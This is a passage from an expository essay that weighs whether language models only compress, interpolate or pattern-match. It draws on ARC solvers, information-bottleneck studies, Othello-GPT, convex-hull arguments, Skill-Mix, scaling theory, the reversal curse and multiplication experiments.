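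But CompressARC's performance also depended on how Liao and Gu designed its network. They made it treat rotated, reflected and recolored versions of a puzzle alike, and gave it operations suited to grids. They used a separate set of training puzzles to guide that design. According to ARC Prize, the organization that runs the contest, CompressARC scored only about 4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot, a system without neural networks that generates small programs, keeps and varies those that compress the examples best, and uses built-in pattern detectors to guide the search. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24.0%, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.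 As the paper's title implies, compression is only one of three ingredients. The system uses it to choose the best program, but search has to find that program first.

These solvers show that compression can produce answers to new problems, which a pure copy could not, but language models might not compress in this way. Training a language model reduces the bits needed to encode the text but does not directly penalize complexity in the model, and a network with billions of parameters can store many special cases.

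### The blurry JPEG

The best-known statement of the opposite view is *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023), published in *The New Yorker*. It begins with a photocopier at a German construction company. The original floor plan had three rooms, labeled 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters, but on the copy all three were labeled 14.13. To save space, the machine had stored one label and reused it for the others because they looked similar. The copy was sharp, so nothing about it looked wrong.

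Chiang, a science fiction writer, thinks ChatGPT treats the web in much the same way, and that readers don't notice the loss because the text is fluent. On this account, a hallucination (a plausible but false answer) is a compression artifact, like the wrong label. The analogy also explains why ChatGPT rewords text so well, since it no longer has the original wording.

This is right as a description of storage. A model plus the codes from arithmetic coding can restore a text exactly, but the model alone can't restore most of what it trained on. The dispute is over which information training keeps. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a reply on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, compares training to making concentrated orange juice. It treats everything people have written as one random sample of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness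 and keeps the structure, as a factory removes the water, and adding new randomness produces new text of the same kind. A JPEG can't do this, because it stores one particular picture. Whether a language model is more like the picture or the concentrate depends on what it discards, and researchers can try to measure this.

### What language models discard

Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948, deals with this choice. The rate is the number of bits an encoding keeps about the original, and the distortion is the resulting error. For any acceptable level of distortion, there is a lowest possible rate. The MP3 format achieves a low rate by dropping frequencies that people can't hear, which makes it poorly suited to recording a dog whistle.

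The information bottleneck is a version of this theory in which the only error that counts is failure to predict. Call the input X, the thing to be predicted Y, and the internal representation Z. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits that Z reveals about X, and I(Y;Z) is the number it reveals about Y. The best representation minimizes

I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

where β sets how much each bit about Y is worth. For example, suppose X is one of eight equally likely cards, four red and four black, and Y is the card's color. A representation that identifies the card keeps 3 bits about X to get 1 bit about Y. One that records only the color keeps 1 bit and predicts just as well.

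In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that neural networks train in two phases. They first gain information about the label and then discard irrelevant information about the input, which is supposed to help them generalize to new cases. Later experiments cast doubt on how general this is. One found that whether the second phase occurs can depend on the type of unit in the network, and another found that networks can generalize without it.

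In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) looked for the two phases in language models. They ran 10,000 samples of web text through published copies of the OLMo2 models saved at intervals during training. X was the text up to a given token, Y was the text that followed, and Z was the pattern of activity inside the network. They estimated the information by comparing how much these patterns varied overall with how much they varied for any one token or short phrase. Their measure of optimality is I(Y;Z) divided by I(X;Z), which is 1 for the representation that records only the card's color and 1/3 for the one that identifies the card.

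The models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters went through both phases, and the second began roughly when their loss stopped falling quickly. The model with 1 billion parameters completed the first phase but then drifted slowly away from the optimum. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress data of a given complexity. Across 47 finished models from six families, the amount of information about Y alone did not predict scores on six benchmarks. Optimality did, with a correlation of 0.52, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the models' ranking. A better predictor, with a correlation of 0.76, was how clearly a model's internal activity distinguished answers that people preferred from those they rejected. So it matters which information a model keeps, as well as how efficiently it keeps it.

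Conklin's companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, explains why forgetting might help a model handle new cases. Two recordings of the same song may have almost no bits in common when stored in a format that preserves everything. Once the irrelevant differences are removed, the recordings are close together, and the model can treat a third recording the same way.

This is a good reason to reject the idea that lossy compression is always a defect. But the measurements don't show that models learn rules about the world. The calculation becomes impractical for long contexts, so Conklin and colleagues considered phrases of at most four tokens, and most of their results use single tokens or three-token phrases. A system that had learned only which short phrases go together might do well on this measure. The study also uses a simplified version of the theoretical limit, which is looser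 than the true one. Finally, it measures what information a model's activity retains about the passage it is processing, whereas Chiang is concerned with what its parameters retain from the web.

### Recovering the board from the moves

Researchers can use a game to check whether a model has recovered the process behind its data, because that process is fully known. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on records of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color, so whether a move is legal depends on the state of the whole board. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3", from 20 million random legal games, without the board or the rules.

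In new games, the move it ranked most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. This copy still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained a second, smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. It misread about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for a probe trained on an untrained model. A probe could find information that the model does not use, so they also changed the activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite color. The model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, whereas the old predictions would have had 2.68. The method worked equally well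 for boards that no legal game can produce, which could not have appeared in the model's training data.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that the model's representation of the board was simpler than it had seemed. The model represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers have found similar representations in models that play chess, and representations of space and time in large language models, though they still debate the extent of this.

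Othello-GPT is strong evidence that training on prediction alone can recover hidden structure, since the board was never in the data. But Othello has exact rules, and 20 million error-free records is a lot of data for one board game. A version trained on about 112,000 championship games made illegal moves 5.17% of the time. Much of what people write about has messier rules and far fewer reliable records.

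### Whether the model itself compresses

Even if training extracts the rules, the intelligence may lie in the training process rather than in the model. The Skeptic in Patel's debate therefore denies that compression is itself intelligence. In the Skeptic's view, Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and Einstein together with the finished theory is no more intelligent than Einstein alone. Plato, likewise, was not an idiot for knowing no modern biology. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, compressed the internet. The model is only the product of that process, so it may be unable to compress anything new.

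The results of Delétang and colleagues count against this. Their models had fixed parameters, yet they generally compressed each 2,048-byte stretch of data better the further they read into it, because they picked up its regularities along the way. This is how Chinchilla could compress images and speech. Its training data may have included some images encoded as text, though the researchers think this is unlikely. The small model trained only on Wikipedia made images more than twice as large, but with a larger model and broader training, the trained model can itself compress unfamiliar data.

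Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that what a training procedure rewards isn't enough to establish what the trained system can do. The human brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input, yet nobody concludes that people can only predict sensations.

Still, learning within a prompt falls well short of discovering relativity. It covers a limited amount of data, and the model doesn't store what it learned in its parameters. The Skeptic also doubts that gradient descent could make such a discovery, because it improves a solution gradually, whereas Einstein had to find the right equations when the many variations on them were all equally wrong. CompressARC is a small counterexample, since it uses gradient descent and finds exact rules from a handful of examples. But those rules are very simple, and its designers built in much of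 what the rules have in common.

### Whether a perfect predictor could exceed its data

Beren Millidge (August 2025) raises a different objection, which would apply even to a flawless compressor. Pretraining brings a model closer to the distribution of text on the web. That text contains no superintelligent behavior, so a perfect copy of the distribution would contain none either. Even if a model contained the knowledge needed to make advanced AI safe, its most probable continuation of "The solution to alignment is:" would still be what people write today, that nobody has solved the problem. Presenting the prompt as a textbook from 2050 would not help, because such text appears on today's web mainly in discussions of prompting and on strange forums. More scale could make matters worse, because a half-trained model might happen to generalize beyond its data and then lose that ability as it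 fitted the data better, just as children say "goed" before they learn "went".

One reply is that predicting a text is sometimes harder than writing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives the example of a list in which each entry is the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. The person who made the list chose 83 and 97 and multiplied them to get 8,051. A model reading from left to right sees 8,051 first and has to factor it to predict the primes. If the primes were large enough, no human could do this, but writing the list would still be easy. The same is true of ordinary text, where a scientist reporting an experiment only has to write down what happened, but a model that reads the description of the method has to predict the result.

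Perfect prediction can therefore require more ability than the people who wrote the text had. This defeats the simplest version of Millidge's argument, but a task can reward an ability that training never produces. A model that can't factor 8,051 loses only a few bits on a rare kind of list, so gradient descent can reduce prediction error more by improving other predictions. Millidge also accepts that the web contains much indirect evidence about the people who wrote it and how they think, and that a model might combine existing knowledge into discoveries. But many explanations can fit the same text, and a model that only reads can't run an experiment to choose between them.

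The harder part of the objection is that a model trained only to predict will give the typical continuation even if it could work out a better one. A prompt that singled out the better one might have to contain much of the answer already. Millidge thinks reinforcement learning partly solves this, because it can reward a correct answer even when it is not what people usually write. This training is then limited by how well a person or program can judge the answers.

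## What it means to say that a model only interpolates

Millidge's objection concerns which answer a model gives when it could give several. The interpolation reading concerns which questions it can answer at all. People who say that a model succeeds only "between" its training examples mean at least four different things:

- The new case is inside the convex hull of the training examples, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all.
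- It is near a curved surface that the model has learned from them.
- It comes from the same process that produced them.
- It combines parts that each appear somewhere in them.

An image can meet one of these definitions and fail the others. Averaging a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 7, pixel by pixel, usually gives a gray smudge. The smudge is inside the hull by definition, but nobody writes digits like that, so it is off the surface and does not come from the same process.

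### Inside the convex hull

A point is in the convex hull of the training points if it is a weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For three people who are 150, 160 and 180 centimeters tall, the hull is every height from 150 to 180. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Going beyond the hull means giving a good answer for any point outside it.

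Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that successful models extrapolate almost all the time. A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in even one direction, and high-dimensional data has a great many directions. Even a small picture of a digit has 784 dimensions, one for each pixel. A related reason, given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional object is near its boundary. The outermost 5% of the radius accounts for about 10% of the area of a disc, but 99.4% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball.

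For N training points spread evenly through a ball with d dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues state that a new point will almost certainly fall inside the hull only if

N > 2^(d/2) / d

With 100 dimensions, the condition requires about 11 trillion points (2^50 / 100). That many is attainable, since some language models train on 15 trillion tokens. But the condition is much too weak for a new point, because it comes from a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about how many points it takes before at least one of them is likely to be inside the hull of the others. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) gives the threshold for a new point as roughly d^(d/2), which is 10^100 for 100 dimensions. For points in a cube, it is about 2.14^d, or 10^33. Both formulas are exact only in the limit of very many dimensions, but they strengthen the conclusion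 of Balestriero and colleagues.

The same holds for real images. A trained network described each photograph in ImageNet, a large labeled collection, with 512 numbers. When only 10 of these numbers were kept, 90% of the test photographs fell inside the hull of the training photographs. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. Since networks classify such photographs well, they can succeed outside the hull.

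### Near a learned surface

Defenders of the interpolation reading can reply that they always meant interpolation along a manifold, not within the hull. François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI puzzles, relies on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural data occupies a thin, smooth, curved surface within the space of possible inputs. For example, almost every random grid of pixels is noise, but one handwritten digit can morph gradually into another while remaining a valid digit at every step. According to Manning's *Fundamentals of machine learning*, an overview of a chapter in Chollet's textbook, a network learns to approximate this surface and generalizes by moving along it between examples. On this account, it can handle only inputs very close to its training examples. Going beyond interpolation would mean succeeding on cases far from every training example,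 or off the surface altogether.

The hull result doesn't refute Chollet. Suppose, for example, that all the data lies on a circle. The hull of the training points is a polygon whose corners are those points, so every other point on the circle is outside it, however many training points there are. Yet each new point lies between two training points along the curve. Balestriero and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a single curved line that wound through many dimensions. The chance that a new point landed inside the hull depended on how many dimensions the line wound through, and the fact that the data varied in only one way did not raise it. They took this as further evidence against interpolation, but it only shows that the hull is a poor measure of closeness along a curve.

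Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked for such a surface inside small image classifiers. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress the activity of each classifier's last hidden layer, which had 128 units, into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. With four to eight numbers, the classifier did as well on the reconstructed activity as on the original, and in those coordinates most test images were inside the hull of the training images.

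Balestriero and colleagues had warned that reducing dimensions can create this impression. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which is inside the hull of the others, and showed that popular methods of reducing data to two dimensions make many of them appear to be inside it. The preserved accuracy partly addresses this concern, because it shows that the few coordinates keep the information needed to classify the images. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that being close to training examples mattered more than being inside the hull. The closer a test image was to training examples, the more likely the classifier was to get it right, and this pattern was stronger in the better classifiers. Chollet's account predicts this, although the evidence comes only from small networks that sort images into ten categories.

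How much interpolation limits a model depends on the surface it interpolates over, which training creates. The network that learned to add by rotation places numbers on circles, where every unseen pair falls among pairs it trained on. This network interpolates and also has the complete rule for its task.

### From the same process

Other people mean that models fail out of distribution, meaning on cases from a different process than the one that produced the training data. Being out of distribution has little to do with being outside the hull, because in high dimensions even new cases from the same process fall outside it. To go beyond the training distribution, a model has to succeed on cases that the original process would not have produced. Othello-GPT did this when it kept making legal moves in games with an opening that Li and colleagues had removed from its training data.

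This version of the claim is clear when researchers control the training data, as they do in some tests of reasoning. For a model trained on the web, the process that produced the data is roughly all human writing, and nobody can say where that ends. *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, a LessWrong post, is about an AI researcher who holds that models can't go outside their training distribution. A commenter on the post points out that if "inside" includes everything anyone has written and everything one could make by recombining it, it is hard to say what would be outside. People can still explain any failure afterwards by saying the question must have been outside.

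### Recombining known parts

A model would go beyond recombination if it used a part that appears nowhere in its data, such as a new concept. How seriously a model is limited if it can't do this depends partly on how many ways the parts in its data can be combined.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests this by asking a model for a short text that combines k randomly chosen language skills on a randomly chosen topic. One task was to write three sentences about dueling that included a self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism (an inference from what is true of most members of a group) and a fact of everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote as a duelist whose victory is as certain as an object's fall to the ground, who is nimble because most renowned duelists are, and who could lose only because of uneven ground. It used four sentences instead of three, but corrected this when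 asked to check its answer.

With 1,000 skills, the number of ways to choose five is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / 120 ≈ 8.25 trillion

Yu and colleagues estimate that RedPajama, a large public training corpus, has at most 50 billion sentences. Even if each sentence showed a different combination of five skills, more than 99% of the possible combinations would be missing, so a model that can handle most combinations can't have seen all the ones it handles.

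The actual test was smaller. It used 101 skills and 100 topics, which give about 7.9 billion tasks with five skills, fewer than the corpus has sentences. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how rare each combination was. After they removed the 17 most common skills, the average skill had a frequency of at most 1.44% and the average topic at most 0.22%. The expected number of appearances of a given combination of five skills and a topic is then at most

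0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

So no more than about 7% of the combinations should appear in the corpus, but GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of the combinations. Even if it had copied every combination that does appear, more than a third of its successes would have been new. With six skills, the expected number of appearances is below 0.001. GPT-4 still succeeded on 8%, so nearly all of those successes must have been new.

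GPT-4 scored 36% on tasks with five skills. Its score fell to 24% when Yu and colleagues deducted points for naming a skill in the text, and to 12% when they also removed the common skills. Most other models struggled on tasks with three skills. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, for example, got full marks on 2% of them.

The estimate has several weaknesses. It assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. It uses RedPajama in place of GPT-4's unpublished training data, and GPT-4 graded its own work. The sample was also small: if the 12% comes from the original 100 combinations, only about 40 would have contained no common skill, and GPT-4 would have succeeded on about five. The result for six skills is more reliable, because even one success would almost certainly involve a new combination.

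The test is based on Arora and Goyal's *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), which assumes that each piece of text requires a random combination of skills. Most combinations never occur in training, but a model whose loss keeps falling has to get better at combining skills as well as at single skills. As Yu and colleagues summarize it, making a model ten times larger roughly doubles the number of skills it can combine. If the assumption holds, the theory supports premise 2, that falling loss brings general ability, but only for tasks that combine skills already in the data.

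Models can also learn to combine skills from examples. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B on about 14,000 texts by GPT-4, each using one, two or three skills. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. After this training, the model's success rate at combining three skills of other kinds, such as logic and everyday physics, rose from 4% to 37%. Training only on single-skill texts raised it to 5%, so most of the gain came from seeing skills combined. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of combining. However, its success rate was only 9% with four skills and 2% with five.

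More recent models still lose some accuracy when they have to switch between skills. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses chains of two to ten questions, where each question depends on the previous answer and comes from a different field. The table shows average accuracy in five fields, on multi-step questions that need only one skill and on mixed chains.

| Model | One skill | Mixed chain | Change (points) |
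|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 76.3% | −5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0% | 70.7% | −4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 68.2% | −4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.9% | 19.9% | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4% | 15.8% | −12.6 |

The most common mistake was to keep using the previous question's skill and form of answer. He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a different version of the last model in the table, with reinforcement learning that rewarded both correct answers and naming the right skill at each step. Its score on the whole benchmark rose from 34.4% to 68.4%, so training can remove at least part of the weakness. The task differs from Skill-Mix because the model uses the skills one after another instead of all at once. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) also reports interference between skills that small models had learned separately. Its checks that each skill worked alone are important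 because a model can't combine a skill it never learned.

### Why an interpolator's loss could fall smoothly

It might seem that a model whose loss keeps falling over many orders of magnitude must be doing more than interpolating. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, offer a theory on which interpolation would produce just such a curve. On their account, a network divides the data surface into small cells and uses a simple linear approximation in each. If the surface has d dimensions and each cell has sides of length s, the number of cells is proportional to 1/s^d, and so is the number of parameters N. The error in each cell is proportional to s^2. The avoidable part of the loss grows with the square of the error, so it is proportional to s^4. Putting these together gives

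avoidable loss ∝ 1/N^(4/d)

On a surface with two dimensions, halving the sides of the cells takes four times as many parameters and cuts the avoidable loss to a sixteenth. With 20 dimensions, the same cut takes about a million times as many parameters. When the surface has many dimensions, the loss therefore falls slowly and smoothly over a huge range of model sizes.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. They measured the dimension of the surface from the distances between neighboring patterns of activity, and the dimension closely matched 4 divided by the scaling exponent. A simple image classifier also fitted the theory.

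Language models fit the theory less well. The exponent Kaplan and colleagues found, 0.076, implies a surface of about 53 dimensions, but a small GPT-2 model measured at least 90. This is consistent with the theory, because 4/d is a lower limit on the exponent and models can improve faster on tasks with special structure, but Sharma and Kaplan had expected the exponent to be about equal to 4/d. The mismatch is worse with the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which separates out the floor of the loss and has an exponent of 0.34, implying only about 12 dimensions.

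Some tasks have special structure because they split into independent parts. When the target was the sum of a function with three inputs and another with six, the exponent matched the six-dimensional part alone, although the whole surface had about nine dimensions. The network could learn each part separately, so it did not need cells for every combination of the two. If language has parts like this, a model could interpolate within each part and still handle combinations it had never seen.

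A smooth curve is therefore compatible with interpolation but isn't evidence that models only interpolate, because a network could also reduce its loss smoothly by learning many separate rules one after another.

### When the claim is both true and limiting

Calling a language model "just" a pattern matcher raises the same problem. The description fits both a network that has memorized its training set and one that has learned to add, so we can't use it to predict which tasks a model will fail. The word "just" implies a limit without any argument for it. A model's failures don't establish that limit either, since almost any real task is familiar in some respects and new in others. To show that models extrapolate worse than people, researchers would have to give both the same unfamiliar tasks.

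Models constantly leave the convex hull of their training data, and they would be severely limited if they could not. They may well only recombine known parts, but that rules out little. People also produce much of their new work by combining known ideas, and even the new proofs that AI has found may consist of known steps in a new arrangement.

Chollet's claim could be both true and limiting if it meant that accuracy falls with distance from the training examples, on a measure of distance chosen before the test, and that no amount of scale removes this fall. A model would then need examples close to every new kind of task, which would seriously weaken premise 2. Bonnasse-Gahot's results with classifiers support the claim that accuracy falls with distance. But there is no agreed measure of distance for large language models, and the results of He and colleagues give some reason to doubt that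 the fall persists at any scale, because the strongest models lost the least accuracy when they had to combine skills.

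## The reversal curse, multiplication and other failures to combine known facts

In 2023 GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not name her son. Anyone who knows the first fact can easily work out the second, so failures like this suggest that a model has stored sentences without connecting them. They are some of the best evidence for the deflationary readings. But a failure can have several causes, and one way to tell them apart is to test which changes fix it.

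| Cause of the failure | What should remove it |
|---|---|
| The model only recalls answers | Training on the same case or a very similar one, and nothing else |
| The architecture can't do the task | Only a different kind of network |
| Training presented the material in an unhelpful way | The same network with different data or a different training objective |
| The model had to answer immediately | Written working, or a tool such as a calculator |

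A single failure can have several causes. The best-known examples come from 2023 and 2024, and any weakness that later models lack was not a permanent limit.

### Facts stored in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested models on invented people, so no model could have already read about them. A typical statement was that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". Some statements put the name first and others the description. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model further) on a small dataset with 30 rewordings of each statement, then asked it about the same people in new words. The table shows how often the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave exactly the right answer.

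| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, GPT-3 assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the dataset, so training had left no detectable trace of the fact in that direction. The result was the same for four sizes of GPT-3, the largest 500 times the size of the smallest. Adding facts about 30 other people in both orders did not help, although it could have taught the model that such statements are reversible.

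The test on real people was harder to interpret. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent from each pair, it named the child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the web contains more sentences in which the celebrity comes first, but they could not inspect GPT-4's training data. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold personal information. That can't be the whole explanation, because Meta's Llama-1 models had no such training and were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

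Reversing a statement is not always valid. If Alice is a doctor, it doesn't follow that any given doctor is Alice. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the task using pairs of inverse relations, such as "mother of" and "child of". Berglund and colleagues made reversal valid by writing descriptions that each fitted only one person.

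The reversal curse probably results from how models are trained. On the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the model has to predict "Mary" after reading the first four words. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters to strengthen the link from "Tom Cruise" to "Mary Lee Pfeiffer". The model never has to predict "Tom Cruise" from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", so nothing strengthens the link in that direction. A comment on *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, a LessWrong post about the paper, sketches how this might look inside the network. One unit becomes active when "Cruise" follows "Tom" and raises the probability of "Mary", but the same unit can't use "Mary" to raise the probability of "Tom".

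The failure disappears when the statement is in the prompt, where the model can read both names before it answers. Given the statement and three worked examples, GPT-3 reversed it correctly in 97% to 100% of cases, even in its smallest version. So GPT-3 could apply the rule that these statements are reversible, but training had not applied that rule to the facts the model stored.

### Training that stores both directions

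Changing how models are trained removes much of the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which has a different training objective. After training on statements with the name first, GLM answered about 80% of the reversed questions correctly and Llama answered none. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

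Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024) used every training text twice, once forward and once backward, while keeping names intact. "Paris is the capital of France" would also appear as "France of capital the is Paris". With the same computing power, this gave far better results on reversal tasks than ordinary training. They explain that even training on the whole internet doesn't solve the problem, because a rare fact may appear in only one order.

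In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed only the fine-tuning data. Their one-billion-parameter model succeeded on 50% of reversal tasks, compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone. They also proved that even a one-layer transformer can overcome the reversal curse with this data, so the curse is not a limit of the transformer architecture, which nearly all current language models use.

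*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models whose training had removed the reversal curse. The models succeeded only if training had made them predict the name they would later need to produce. Internally, they seemed to store the forward and reverse versions of a fact as separate entries, rather than in one form they could use in either direction.

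The memorization reading describes quite well how these models store individual facts, but it fits their reasoning much less well, because they could reverse a fact as soon as it was in the prompt. That ability also makes the failure less important in practice, since a model with a search engine can often find the sentence it needs and read it.

### Combining two stored facts

A related test is whether models can combine facts that they learned separately. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked questions that each required two of them. Llama answered questions about single facts perfectly. It also did well on the two-fact questions when it could write out its reasoning, but it got none of them right when it had to answer directly.

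However, models could often combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, a model could often identify the creator of Kevin's favorite programming language. Models also succeeded when both invented facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt. These successes rule out a general inability to take two steps without writing out the first. Models may find a fact about Python easier to use in an intermediate step because Python appears in thousands of training contexts, while an invented fact appears only in a narrow set of sentences.

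More recent models can take more reasoning steps without writing them out. In January 2026 Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reported that Gemini 3 Pro immediately answered 46% of two-step questions and 18% of three-step questions correctly. When the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question, these scores rose to 60% and 34%. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but processing them gives the network more computation. The same filler raised Claude Opus 4's score on two-step questions from 17% to 31%. At least part of the difficulty was therefore too little computation before the answer, rather than missing facts.

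Writing out the steps helps when the question indicates which facts to look up, as the question about Kevin does, but some problems give no such indication. To connect two obscure results, a scientist first has to notice that they are related, and a model that stores each result as a separate one-way association may have nothing to prompt it to do so.

### Multiplication as a chain of steps

Multiplication allows a more exact test because researchers can write down every step that leads to the answer. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) represents each problem as a computation graph, with a point for every number in the calculation and arrows from each number to those computed from it.

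For 7 × 49, the starting points are 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the last digit is 3 and the 6 carries over. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the 6 gives 34, and putting 34 in front of the 3 gives 343. The longest chain runs from 9 to 63, 6, 34 and 343, so the graph is four steps deep. Longer numbers produce deeper and wider graphs.

In the first half of 2023, GPT-4 gave the right answer 59% of the time when multiplying two three-digit numbers, and ChatGPT did so 55% of the time. Models got nearly all of the smallest problems right and almost none of the largest, which had up to five digits in each number. Showing GPT-4 examples of written working improved its scores at most sizes, but the scores still fell to zero as the problems grew, so a lack of working explained only part of the failure.

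Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes but failed on larger ones. Training it on problems with every step written out had the same result. Sixty passes through the data, which cost $50,000, did not produce grokking, the sudden change from memorizing to a general rule. They estimated that covering every problem up to five digits by five digits, with the steps written out, would cost about $700 million. If every ability required this kind of coverage, premise 3, that dangerous ability will arrive soon and at an affordable cost, would be very doubtful.

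They also looked for signs that GPT-3 was matching problems to parts of its training data. For each number in its working, they checked whether the entire calculation leading to that number had appeared in training. Such matches were significantly more common when the final answer was right. When GPT-3 multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a problem size it had not trained on, 82.3% of its correct answers followed working with at least one error. It probably reached many of those answers by some method other than the working it showed.

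Models also tended to get some digits right in otherwise wrong answers. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn it as a small table. These results are good evidence of pattern matching in the models of 2023. But the evidence from matching calculations is weaker than it looks, because calculations that appear often in training may also be easier.

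### How errors accumulate

Even a model that has learned every step can fail on a long calculation. If it gets each step right with probability 1 − e, and errors are independent, the chance of completing n steps without an error is

(1 − e)^n

With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Dziri and colleagues used results like this to argue that transformers may be inherently limited on long problems.

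But by the same formula, a small improvement in accuracy per step can let a model complete much longer tasks. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it would complete 100 steps about 90% of the time, and the length at which it succeeds half the time would rise from 69 steps to 693. A model that seems incapable of long tasks might therefore become good at them after an improvement that is barely noticeable on short ones.

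The formula also assumes that no error is ever corrected. Dziri and colleagues give a second result that allows for a chance c of returning to the right path at each step. Accuracy on very long problems can then be no higher than

c / (c + e)

They considered only lucky recoveries, so they expected c to be tiny. A model that checks its work could recover much more often. If e is 1% and c is 10%, the limit is 91%. Neither formula depends on anything specific to language models, so both would also apply to a person working by hand. The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper on long puzzles, drew attention to the empirical question of whether today's reasoning models correct themselves reliably.

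### Why training misses the middle digits

To find out why ordinary training fails at multiplication, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, compared small networks that had learned it with ones that had not. Suppose the digits of the two numbers are a0, a1, a2 and so on and b0, b1, b2 and so on, counting from the right. To find digit k of the answer, one first calculates

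s_k = the sum of all products a_i × b_j for which i + j = k

and adds the carry from the digit before. The last digit of this total is the digit of the answer, and the rest carries over. For 12 × 34, the ones digit is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens total is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which leaves 0 and carries 1. The hundreds total is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

When both numbers have four digits, the thousands digit depends on ten such products. A network that has to answer immediately must collect all of them from different places in the question. After ordinary training on 80,800 problems, a two-layer network got fewer than 1% of answers completely right, although about 81% of its digits were correct. It learned the digits near both ends of the answer but never the four in the middle. A 12-layer network did no better.

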